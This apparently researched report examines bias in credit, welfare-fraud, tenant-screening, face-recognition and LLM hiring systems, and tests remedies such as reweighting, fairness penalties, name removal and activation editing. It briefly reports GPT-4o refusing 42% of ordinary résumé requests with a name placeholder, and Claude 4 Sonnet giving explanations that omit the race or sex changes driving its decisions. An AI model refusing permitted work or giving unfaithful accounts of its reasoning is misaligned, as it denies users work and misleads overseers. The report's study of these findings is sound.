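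The area under the curve (AUC) measures a score's accuracy as the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen borrower who repays above a randomly chosen one who defaults. The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for everyone else.

A model might be less accurate for these groups because they are a small part of its training data, or because it cannot legally use race. Blattner and Nelson tested both explanations by building their own models from up to 219 facts in each credit report. Neither training a separate model for each group nor giving smaller groups more weight narrowed the accuracy gap much. Differences in the credit records, such as few past loans or a short history, explained about half of the gap, so a developer cannot remove it with a better algorithm.

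Poor information can hurt a group even if the errors are as often too high as too low. A lender who knows that a signal is noisy should rely on it less, and should move its estimate of the applicant towards the group's average. If creditworthiness and errors both follow a normal distribution, as the study assumes, the best estimate is:

estimate = average + w × (signal − average), where w = V / (V + E)

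V is the variance of true creditworthiness within the group, and E is the variance of the error. In an invented example, two groups both average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, so V is 100. If the error in the first group has a standard deviation of 5, w is 0.8, and an applicant whose signal is 70 gets an estimate of 66. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the error is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants. If the second group's error is larger by that ratio, its standard deviation is 11, w falls to about 0.45, and the same signal gives an estimate of 59. A lender that requires 60 approves the first applicant and rejects the second.

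Noise also helps weak applicants by raising their estimates. But if the cut-off is above the group's average, as it probably is where lenders reject most applicants, more people lose than gain.

In the mortgage data, lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and more than 50% of others. Blattner and Nelson calculated that if credit scores were equally precise for both groups, the minority approval rate would rise by eight percentage points, removing about half the gap. Low-income applicants also had an approval rate of about 35%, but theirs would rise by only 0.8 points, partly because better scores would also expose applicants whom lenders had been approving by mistake. Equal precision would therefore roughly halve the approval gap only for minority applicants, although the study's abstract says it would roughly halve disparities for disadvantaged groups in general.

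These figures come from a model of the mortgage market that assumes competition is perfect and lenders know how noisy each group's scores are. The researchers also inferred race from names and addresses. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

The calculation left differences in actual default risk unchanged, including any caused by workplace discrimination. The problem can also perpetuate itself, because a rejected applicant has no loan to repay and so cannot build the repayment record that would support the next application.

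### More checks on the same conduct

A check can harm one group more than another even if the software behind it is equally accurate for both. Suppose 5% of families in each of two groups have made a mistake on a benefits form. If the tax office checks 40% of one group and 10% of the other, it will penalise 2% of the first and 0.5% of the second for the same conduct. It will also investigate a larger share of the families in the first group who made no mistakes.

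In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud between 2004 and 2019. It stopped their benefits and ordered them to repay everything they had received, sometimes over a tiny mistake, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), an article on a parliamentary inquiry into the scandal. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes, though this figure does not show how many removals the debts caused. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

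DutchNews.nl (2023) reports that the tax office treated dual nationality as a sign of possible fraud and processed dual nationals' data in an unlawful and discriminatory way. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues write in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that the office used a machine-learning model as one way to choose parents to investigate, but that the extent of the model's role "remains unclear". Officials decided to demand the full amount back over small mistakes, and that decision would have ruined families however the office had selected them.

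The number of victims is also uncertain. By January 2024, 68,376 people had come forward and 33,335 had passed a first check that entitled them to €30,000 (DutchNews.nl, 2024). In June 2026, the newspaper NRC found that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation (Kiddie.nl, 2026). The government had assumed that its records of letters to parents were incomplete, so it believed parents who said they never received one (NL Times, 2026).

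Many people are still waiting for full compensation for their losses. In early 2026, the government told the Dutch parliament that it still aimed to compensate every parent by the end of 2027. In February, thousands of parents received letters demanding repayment of debts that the tax office had frozen in 2021. The debts had since grown with interest, according to DutchNews.nl's *Families in tax office scandal “shocked” by repayment demands* (2026).

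### Rotterdam's risk scores

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a predictive model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk of fraud. It investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people each year, sometimes by visiting their homes. Braun and colleagues, working with the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, obtained the model and its training data. The model's 315 inputs included age, sex, language skills, and caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance.

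As in a name-swap audit, the reporters changed one trait at a time and compared the scores. Speaking Dutch poorly rather than well made a person 2.22 times as likely to be in the highest-risk group, and being a woman rather than a man made a person 1.25 times as likely. When the reporters compared recipients without changing any traits, those in financial difficulty were more than twice as likely as the others to be in the group. Combining traits increased the effect, and a migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged.

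These results show that the model gave some groups higher scores, but not that the scores were wrong. Rotterdam did not release the records of who had committed fraud, so the reporters could not compare error rates. There are still good reasons to distrust the scores. Age had the largest effect, with young people scoring highest, but the training data included only 52 people under 27, and a representative sample would have had about 880. The city's own evaluation found the model only 50% better than random selection. Random checks found some irregularity in about 21% of cases, so if the model's rate was 50% higher than that, around two-thirds of the people it flagged would have done nothing wrong.

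The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights concluded that classifying people as high-risk because of their language is indirect discrimination by origin. Rotterdam accepted the reporters' overall findings and agreed that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. According to a report republished by the Pulitzer Center, the city had already paused the model in 2021, after outside auditors warned that some of the data could produce biased results and that people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them.

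### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam wanted to avoid these mistakes with Smart Check, a model that scored new welfare applications to decide which to investigate. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city limited the model to 15 inputs, left out sex, age and nationality, and avoided known proxies such as postcodes. It also consulted a council of benefit recipients and their advocates, who objected that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and asked the city to stop.

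The first version of Amsterdam's welfare fraud algorithm was biased against migrants despite the city's efforts to make it unbiased. The table uses figures from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

| Measure for the first version | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
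| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and on Dutch applicants by the last, which is the same kind of conflict as in the COMPAS dispute. The city chose to equalise the second measure so that each group would face the same burden of needless investigations.

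To narrow the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to applicants with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones, and they did the reverse among cases that had not. This weakened the link between migrant background and suspicion in the data, and the two groups became almost equally likely to be wrongly flagged. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct, widened.

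The city then used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in mid-2023, with an employee checking its results. The bias reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The city stopped the pilot in November 2023, after spending about €500,000.

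The model failed partly because its cut-off was far too low for ordinary applicants. More than half the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports notes that the city could easily have raised the cut-off. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Chance may have contributed, since 1,600 applications leave few wrong flags in each group. The applicants may also have differed from those in the earlier test, so weights chosen to reduce bias in that test could have created bias in this one.

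The pilot is good evidence that a model can pass a fairness test before launch and still produce unfair results afterwards. It is weaker evidence that a fair welfare model is impossible, because the city tried only one correction and stopped after a few months. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026), which covers state risk profiling in nine countries, goes further, arguing that such systems are a smokescreen for structural discrimination.

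### Little choice and weak appeals

A wealthier tenant who gets a bad score can often rent elsewhere or pay someone to contest it. A poorer tenant has fewer options, especially if many landlords buy the same score, because they may all reject the same people, as in the systemic rejection found in hiring.

Mary Louis and another Massachusetts tenant sued the screening company SafeRent in 2022 on behalf of people who pay rent with housing vouchers, a form of public aid. According to National Consumer Law Center's *Louis et al v. Saferent Solutions, LLC et al* (2022), the lawsuit alleged that SafeRent gave disproportionately low scores to Black and Hispanic applicants with vouchers, although the vouchers covered most of their rent. If the score ignored the voucher, it would have measured the risk that tenants could not pay the full rent, even though the government paid most of it.

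SafeRent argued that it could not be liable because landlords made the final decision. The Justice Department supported the tenants' argument that a company can still be responsible if it supplies a score that affects access to housing, as ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement* reports. In July 2023 the judge let most of the case continue.

SafeRent settled for $2.275 million, and the court gave final approval in November 2024. For five years, SafeRent's reports on voucher holders may not include a score or a recommendation to accept or decline. Landlords who request a score must certify that the applicant does not use a voucher, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024). No court has ruled on whether the scores had an unlawful disparate impact.

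People who are wrongly arrested have even less chance to object beforehand. Police use face recognition to compare a picture of a suspect with a database of photographs. If the software wrongly matches one in 100,000 pairs of photographs of different people, a search of a million photographs will return about ten innocent people, even if the real suspect is not in the database. A match is therefore a reason to look for evidence, and the harm comes when police treat the match itself as evidence.

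Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting after facial recognition software wrongly flagged him as a suspect. The city agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its rules (Ed White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). Officers may no longer arrest someone on a face match alone, and they need independent evidence before putting a matched person in a line-up, Biometric Update reports.

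Randal Reid, a Black man from Georgia, spent nearly a week in jail over crimes in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. He told the Associated Press that officers could only tell him to wait for Louisiana to collect him (Fortune, 2023). Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* reports that a Louisiana sheriff's office later agreed to pay $200,000.

Police had the wrong man in both cases, but the settlements did not decide whether they broke the law. In a newer case, where the allegations are still unproven, Robert Dillon sued Florida police and two sheriff's offices in June 2026 (ACLU, *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, 2026). His lawyers say officers did not tell the judge who issued the warrant that the suspect was a regular at the restaurant, while Dillon lived five hours away (ACLU of Florida, 2026).

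By September 2023, at least five Black people had sued American police over arrests like these. This number cannot show whether Black people face a higher risk, because nobody knows how many searches police ran or whose faces they searched for. Government tests of the software are better evidence on error rates.

A right of appeal would help only if people could use it in time, and many benefit recipients doubt its value. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research in which offering a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased their trust in AI for welfare decisions.

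### Whether people decide more fairly

Decisions remain biased when a biased model is replaced by people who are biased too. Amsterdam is unusual because it measured bias in both its model, Smart Check, and its caseworkers. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. When the city abandoned Smart Check, it went back to relying on caseworkers without correcting these biases. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told reporters that going back to the old process was also a decision.

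Doctors did little to correct the hospital model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, although they could see patients' records as well as the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference the researchers could not distinguish from chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%, so a better prediction target would have raised the share more than the doctors' review did.

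The strongest evidence in favour of algorithms comes from bail decisions. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on past cases in New York City and simulated using it in place of judges. Using the model could have reduced the number of defendants jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in the outcome it predicted, mainly failure to return to court, while also reducing racial disparities. However, the researchers had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, and in practice judges may overrule a model selectively.

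The evidence on lending is more mixed. In a 2019 draft of *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Robert Bartlett and colleagues found that algorithmic lenders overcharged Black and Hispanic mortgage borrowers about 40% less than face-to-face lenders did. In the version published in 2022, the two kinds of lender had similar gaps on loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and algorithmic lenders had smaller gaps only on some government-insured loans. Blattner and Nelson cite warnings in other research that machine learning can lower approval rates for disadvantaged groups. In their own simulation, basing decisions on the credit score alone widened the gap in mistaken rejections, so the other information lenders use was helping minority and low-income applicants.

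Whether a model is an improvement therefore depends on the process it replaces. A flawed model can harm more people than a careless official in one office because it can make the same mistake across a country. But Obermeyer and colleagues could retrain a model in weeks or months and measure the result, which nobody can do with a thousand doctors.

### Separating race from poverty

Some of these harms depend mainly on poverty. A welfare-fraud model scores only people who claim welfare, and only low-income tenants qualify for housing vouchers. But poverty cannot explain why Rotterdam's model gave higher scores to people with weak Dutch language skills, because everyone it scored was on welfare and the reporters held their other traits constant. The Dutch tax office's use of dual nationality also singled people out by origin, whatever their income. A false face match depends on a person's appearance,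 though money can affect how quickly that person gets a lawyer and leaves jail.

Credit scores were slightly less accurate for low-income applicants than for minority applicants, but more accurate scores would have raised approvals ten times as much for the minority group. This suggests that low income alone does not explain the result for minority applicants. However, the study does not fully separate income from minority status, because many people belong to both groups and it compared each group with everyone outside it. Comparing minority and White applicants with the same income would be more informative.

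Medical evidence suggests that both poverty and race affect care. Poor patients may get less care because they lack transport, childcare or time off work, even if they have insurance. Race can also affect care directly. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors. Patients who saw a Black doctor accepted significantly more preventive care, and poverty cannot explain that difference because the assignment was random. The trial does not show how much of the $1,801 gap in spending comes from race and how much from poverty.

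In the SafeRent case, the law treated race and income separately, though the score may not have. The US District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *SafeRent Final Approval Order* (2024) describes two settlement classes, one based on income and one for Black and Hispanic voucher holders. A White voucher holder with a low score could belong only to the first, which relied on a state law against discrimination by source of income. In a state without such a law, that tenant could have lost a flat because of the same score and had no comparable claim.

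## Which remedies work when tested

Correcting the target helped the hospital model because the target was the problem. If there is no better target, the developer of a predictive model can change the training data, the training method or the cut-off score, or choose a different model that performs about as well. Language models need other remedies, because an employer that rents one usually cannot retrain it, and its answers may not include a score to adjust.

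### Changing the data

Reweighting makes some past cases count more than others during training. A common version gives each case in group g with outcome y this weight:

weight = P(G = g) × P(Y = y) / P(G = g and Y = y)

Suppose managers rated 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women as suitable. If sex and rating were unrelated, 45 people in each group would be rated suitable. To match that, each woman rated suitable gets a weight of 45/30, or 1.5, and each man rated suitable gets 45/60, or 0.75. In the weighted data, a proxy that reveals only a person's sex no longer helps to predict the rating.

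Amsterdam tried a similar method on its welfare model, but the bias reversed once the city scored real applications. Reweighting also treats the whole difference in ratings as a mistake, which makes the model less accurate if part of the difference is real.

A developer can also repair the inputs. If women in the data have shorter careers than men, the developer can rank each person's years of experience among people of the same sex, then replace it with the figure at that rank in the combined pool. A woman with more experience than 80% of women gets the figure that exceeds 80% of everyone's. Sex then can't be inferred from experience alone, although it might still be inferred from a combination of inputs. The repair discards real information if experience matters for the job. It also requires the developer to use the applicant's sex when deciding, which creates a legal problem.

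### Adding a penalty to training

Ordinary training searches for the model with the smallest average error. A fairness penalty adds a second term:

loss = (1/n) × Σ error(i) + λ × (m_a − m_b)²

Here error(i) is the model's error on case i, n is the number of cases, and m_a and m_b are the average scores of the two groups. The developer chooses λ, which sets how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap between those averages. Suppose one model has an average error of 0.30 and a gap of 0.20, and another has an average error of 0.32 and a gap of 0.05. The first model has the lower loss when λ is 0, but the second does when λ is 1, at 0.3225 compared with 0.340.

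The penalty reduces only the gap that the formula measures. If half of group A scores 0.9, the other half scores 0.1, and everyone in group B scores 0.5, the two groups' average scores are equal and the penalty is zero. An employer that advances everyone above 0.6 would still take half of group A and nobody from group B. Results can also worsen when the people a model scores differ from those in the training data. Pymetrics constrained its models during training to avoid adverse impact, but they later had an adverse impact on Black applicants for 82 positions.

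### Setting different cut-offs

A developer can leave the model alone and change who passes. In this invented example, a lender's scores correctly state each applicant's chance of repaying:

| Chance of repaying | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 40 | 20 |
| 70% | 40 | 40 |
| 40% | 20 | 40 |

With the same 70% cut-off for both groups, the lender approves 80 people in group A and 60 in group B, an impact ratio of 0.75. It can expect 110 of the 140 borrowers to repay. It can also expect that 36 of the 60 rejected applicants would have defaulted, so 146 of its 200 decisions, or 73%, are right.

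To make the selection rates equal without making more loans, the lender must approve 70 people in each group. It turns down ten people in group A who each have a 70% chance of repaying and accepts ten in group B who each have a 40% chance. Defaults rise from 30 to 33, the lender rejects three more people who would have repaid, and accuracy falls to 70%. Moving just three loans from group A to group B is enough to pass the four-fifths rule, with a ratio of 0.82, and accuracy falls only to about 72%.

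The cost depends on which measure the lender equalises. Hardt, Price and Srebro calculated it for American credit scores. A lender that equalised true positive rates kept about 93% of the profit it could make with no fairness requirement, compared with 80% under equalized odds and 70% under equal selection rates. These calculations assume that the recorded outcomes are right. If the ten extra borrowers in group B were really as reliable as the people they replaced, equal selection would cost the lender nothing.

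The main obstacle to group-specific cut-offs in the United States is legal. Title VII forbids different pass marks by race or sex on employment tests, and a lender that set its cut-offs by race would be treating applicants differently because of race. Cut-offs that differ by income are usually easier to defend. A fairness penalty needs group labels only during training, so the finished model can treat two applicants with the same inputs identically. The law on such penalties is less settled.

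### Searching for a better model

Many models can predict equally well while making mistakes on different people. A developer can train hundreds of models with different inputs and settings, discard the inaccurate ones, and keep the one with the smallest gap between groups. The chosen model need not use race or sex to make a decision. This method also suits disparate-impact law, because the developer is looking for the less discriminatory alternative that a claimant could otherwise point to.

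The search can select a model that looks fair only by chance. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of four percentage points, and the developer measures each with an independent standard error of two points. About three will appear to have a gap within half a point of zero. If the developer picks one of those, its true gap is still four points, and the developer will find this out only by testing it on new people.

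A search also cannot supply information missing from the data, such as the loan history absent from the thin credit records that Blattner and Nelson studied. In some datasets, such as the Ukrainian exam results, no selection meets Bell and colleagues' fairness conditions.

### Removing names from what a language model reads

Removing the name is a simple remedy that can be used with any language model. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested it on 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, using 12 pairs of male and female names. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored each candidate from 1 to 10. Candidates with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average. When a filter replaced the names with a placeholder, the gap almost disappeared.

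This result was almost inevitable because removing the name made the male and female versions identical. Any remaining difference in scores was noise. Even with the models set to give their most likely answer, about 17% of these identical pairs got different scores. The result shows that the filter found every name, but not that it would remove bias from résumés that differ in other ways. The placeholder also led GPT-4o to refuse 42% of the requests that contained it.

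Real résumés contain clues besides names. *Small Changes, Big Impact* tested 18 models on résumés from Singapore that had no names but listed languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The models identified ethnicity with F1 scores, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, of at least 0.925. For Gemini 3 Flash, removing activities, volunteering and hobbies made little difference to this score, but also removing languages cut it from 0.97 to 0.13. Hobbies and activities revealed the candidate's sex.

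Wording can also affect the salaries that models estimate. Keita and colleagues found that five models gave estimates 1% to 3% higher for the male version of a résumé than for the female version. The versions differed in name, title and pronouns, and also in descriptions such as "empathetic" or "decisive". To separate these effects, the researchers combined each kind of name with each kind of description in 300 résumés. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. The descriptions accounted for the rest, so removing the names would have left much of the gap in place.

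### Telling the model to be fair

Telling a model to avoid bias takes almost no effort, and Tamkin and colleagues found in 2023 that instructions to ignore traits such as race, sex and age worked well in short invented scenarios. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether such instructions also work in conditions closer to real hiring.

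One study used real résumés from information technology and changed the names to signal race and sex. The models decided whether to interview each candidate. Every request included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. In the simple version of the test, the gaps in interview decisions by race and sex were close to zero.

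The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from a public careers page. The instructions stayed the same, but Mistral Small's racial gap in interview rates rose from 2 percentage points to 11. With details from Meta's careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in any experiment was about 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and some single instructions produced gaps of up to 15. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

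Small changes to the request had unpredictable effects. The racial gap disappeared when the three commercial models had to reason before answering, but it returned when the request also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gap stayed about the same after the researchers deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's page, although those passages had seemed a likely cause. They did not find out why company details affected the gap.

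An employer would not have detected this bias by reading the models' explanations. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's race or sex changed, and none of its explanations mentioned either.

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, April 2026) tested a different instruction, which told models to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion by judging candidates fairly. It also tested asking the models for reasons, with and without that instruction. Seven models judged 120 real résumés with varied names or pronouns.

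Without a fairness instruction or a request for reasons, the models hired women more often than men but mostly offered them less pay. Neither remedy reliably reduced these gaps. The widest pay gap in any industry came from Mistral with the fairness instruction, when it offered women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men. Asking for reasons also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone, so an employer trying to correct a gap could change its whole selection.

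Their measure of success is weak, however. They defined bias as 1 minus a p-value, which rises with sample size as well as with the size of the gap. A tiny gap over many thousands of answers can score close to 1, so a remedy could halve the gap and barely change the score. The work began as a 2024 master's thesis, so the models it covers (Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) are also old.

Hoffstedde and colleagues tested an instruction on newer models that told them, in Japanese, to disregard the candidate's name and sex completely. It reduced the advantage for women by 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval rules out a reduction of more than about 0.07 points, or roughly two-fifths of the original gap. In Llama 3.3, a gap that had been too small to detect became significant under the instruction. They tried only one wording, and another might work better.

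Giving the model a fairer role to play was no more reliable. Keita and colleagues told models to act as either a hurried recruiter or a senior expert with fairness training and a structured method. The expert role widened the salary gap in some models and narrowed it in others. *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models* suggests that such instructions are unreliable because they depend on whatever the model has learned to associate with the word "bias". A request to be fair doesn't specify whether a career break should count, or whether the model should compensate for discrimination elsewhere.

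### Further post-training

A developer can also train a model on examples of the answers it should give. In OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, reinforcement learning greatly reduced harmful gender stereotypes in replies to users whose names it knew. In hiring, however, post-training may widen gaps between groups.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on candidates for 177 occupations, with each candidate's race, sex and disability stated explicitly. Post-trained models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others.

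In the ten models tested both before and after post-training, post-training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and the disability penalty about two and a half times as large. But the earlier versions had barely responded to qualifications either, and post-training made that response three to five times as large. Much of the change may therefore have come from the models starting to use the information in the application, including the parts they should ignore.

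Post-training can also help some groups but not others. In the safety examples used to train Olmo 3, a model with public training data, arguments for a group's equal standing covered disability 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race. This could explain the uneven benefit, but Wang and colleagues did not retrain the model on more disability examples to confirm the cause. Age may have the same problem, since Bone and colleagues found that post-training worsened treatment of older applicants in most model families.

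### Overcorrection

A remedy overcorrects when it replaces one bias with the opposite one. This can easily happen if training rewards favourable treatment of a group without checking the size of the gap. Suppose training shifts every model by three points towards Black applicants. A model that started with a two-point gap against them would end up with a one-point gap in their favour, and a model that started with no gap would end up favouring them by three points. To avoid this, a developer would have to measure the size and direction of the gap after each round of training and stop training when the gap is near zero.

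The models that Wang and colleagues tested leaned slightly towards women and Black candidates even before post-training, so the reversed gaps that Gao and colleagues found may not be overcorrection, although they look like it.

The models that Gerszberg and colleagues tested tended to favour women for hiring but men for pay, so a correction that lowered women's scores across the board might fix the hiring gap and widen the pay gap. Developers would need to check each kind of answer separately.

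The comparison by Wang and colleagues suggests that a model's tilt towards Black applicants would compensate for little of the discrimination by human recruiters. In earlier experiments, employers gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses than White ones, while the average post-trained model favoured them by 9%. If the model screened applicants for one of these employers and the two effects multiplied, Black applicants would still succeed only 74% as often as White ones (1.09 × 0.68 = 0.74). At an employer that did not discriminate, the model would create a gap in favour of Black applicants.

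### Editing the model's internal representation

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called an activation, which changes from layer to layer. A trait such as race often corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of these numbers. Karvonen and Marks used such directions to remove the traits' influence while the model was running, without retraining it.

They first ran the model on invented scenarios about White and Black people and averaged the activations for each group, giving r₁ and r₂. They subtracted one average from the other and divided each number by its usual variation, σ, so that naturally large numbers would not dominate:

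d = (r₁ − r₂) / σ

They then scaled d to a length of one, which gives the direction u. The product ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far an activation v lies along that direction. The midpoint between the two groups is

b = ½ × (⟨r₁, u⟩ + ⟨r₂, u⟩)

and the edit moves every activation to it:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) × u

If the White average lies at 6 along the direction and the Black average at 2, the midpoint is 4. When a résumé produces an activation at 7, the edit moves it back by 3 to the midpoint and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The researchers did the same for sex, in every layer and for every piece of text.

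The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in all the realistic tests, and usually to below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in an alumni group from a historically Black college, such as Howard or Morehouse, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown or Emory. This second result is the strongest evidence for the method, because the researchers had found the direction using different text and more explicit signals of race.

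The models mostly lost little general ability. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, Mistral Small lost 0.1 points, Gemma-2 27B lost 0.5, Gemma-3 27B lost 1.1 and Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7. In settings where the models had shown no bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8%. A cruder edit, which set the activation along the direction to zero instead of to the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

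The edit needs access to the model's internal numbers, so the researchers could test it only on these four open-weight models. An employer that uses GPT or Claude would have to rely on the developer to apply it. The experiment compared only Black candidates with White candidates and men with women. It also didn't compare the edit with further training on the same examples, which might have worked just as well.

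An edit along one straight direction may also leave other traces of the trait. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tried to switch the gender represented inside Llama-2-7B, an older model. Before the change, a separate classifier could identify the original gender from the activations 78% of the time. After several standard edits, that rose to between 89% and 99%. A more complex edit reduced it to 63%, but accuracy at identifying the person's profession fell by 6.7 points. These edits had a different purpose from the one in the hiring test, so the results do not show that it failed. They do suggest that a trait can remain detectable after an edit has changed the model's behaviour, and that the model might still use it in an untested situation.

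### Finding the gap requires demographic data

All these remedies require knowing which group each person belongs to, at least during testing. Researchers who invent résumés assign the group themselves. Employers and lenders often don't have this information about real applicants, or have it only for those who volunteered it.

Analysts sometimes guess race from names and addresses, but wrong guesses hide part of the gap. Suppose two groups are the same size, the guess is right with probability a for both, and mistakes are unrelated to the decision. Then:

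measured gap = (2a − 1) × true gap

If a lender approves 60% of one group and 40% of the other, and guesses about which group each applicant belongs to are right 80% of the time, the measured rates are 56% and 44%, so a 20-point gap appears to be 12 points. In practice the wrong guesses may be related to the lender's decision, for example if guesses are most accurate for people in segregated neighbourhoods, and the measured gap could then be too small or too large.

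European law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin, religion and health, which can prevent a company from checking its AI system for bias. Article 4a of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act creates an exception for detecting and correcting bias. The company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also secure the sensitive data, limit its reuse, control who sees it, keep it from other parties, delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, and record why it was necessary.

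The exception once covered only providers of high-risk systems, a category that includes many tools for hiring and credit. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended the exception to organisations that use such systems, and to providers and users of other AI. The legislators reasoned that bias can also arise from how an organisation uses a system. According to the National Law Review, Europe's data protection authorities had advised in January that processing under the exception should remain strictly necessary and tightly limited.

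The extension permits these checks but does not require them. Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to look for bias, but for systems such as hiring tools it will apply only from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The exception also does not supply the data, since applicants can still decline to state their ethnicity. Sex, age and income are not on the list of sensitive categories, so ordinary data protection rules govern them.

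Two of the safeguards could make good testing harder. A company that deletes its data after correcting a bias would have to collect more to find out whether the bias had returned or reversed, as it did in Amsterdam. The ban on access by other parties seems to prevent companies from giving identifiable sensitive records to independent researchers. Such researchers found disparities in the pymetrics data that the company's own analysis had missed.

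### Results outside the laboratory

Amsterdam's remedy failed, and this is the clearest test of a remedy in real use because the city measured bias both before launch and during the pilot. The pymetrics records cover far more people, but nobody has data on the same models without the constraint, so the constraint may have reduced the disparities without removing them. The evidence for the hospital model's better target comes from existing records, not from patients' later care.

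Some organisations have stopped using a tool. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) recounts that Amazon abandoned a résumé screener that was trained on mostly male hiring records and disadvantaged women. SafeRent agreed not to score tenants with housing vouchers for five years. These steps end the harm from the score but leave the decisions to people who may be just as biased.

The evidence on remedies for language models comes almost entirely from simulations. Karvonen and Marks, Gerszberg and colleagues, and Hoffstedde and colleagues all asked models for decisions that affected no one. An employer could run a stronger test by randomly assigning applications to its usual system or to the same system with a remedy, then comparing who gets interviews and job offers under each version. The test would need thousands of applicants willing to state their race, sex and age, and a recruiter who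 did not know which version had screened each applicant.

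## What government AI institutes dropped

Companies own most of the records that could reveal discrimination, but governments hold large collections of their own. NIST, the US standards agency, used some of them in 2019 to test face recognition.

### NIST's test of face recognition

In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were police mugshots and pictures from visa and immigration applications and border crossings. Most came with a record of the person's age, sex, and either race or country of birth, so the researchers did not have to guess each person's group.

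The simplest task for face recognition software is to check whether two photographs show the same person, as when a traveller scans a passport. If it matches two different people, the error is called a false positive. Many algorithms made this error 10 to 100 times as often with Asian and Black faces as with White ones. Suppose an airport sets its gates so that one White impostor in 100,000 gets through with another White person's passport. If the rate for Black faces is 100 times as high, one Black impostor in 1,000 gets through with another Black person's passport.

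False positives were also more common for women than for men, and for children and old people than for middle-aged adults. The gap between Asian and White faces was much smaller in algorithms from Asian developers. This suggests that training photographs affect the gap, though NIST did not test the cause.

The researchers tested police-style searches separately, using mugshots. Black women had the highest false positive rates, but some algorithms showed no detectable difference between groups, and the fairest were also among the most accurate. A police force that read the results could therefore buy fairer software without giving up accuracy. It could not have learned this from the vendors because they had not tested their products on the same photographs.

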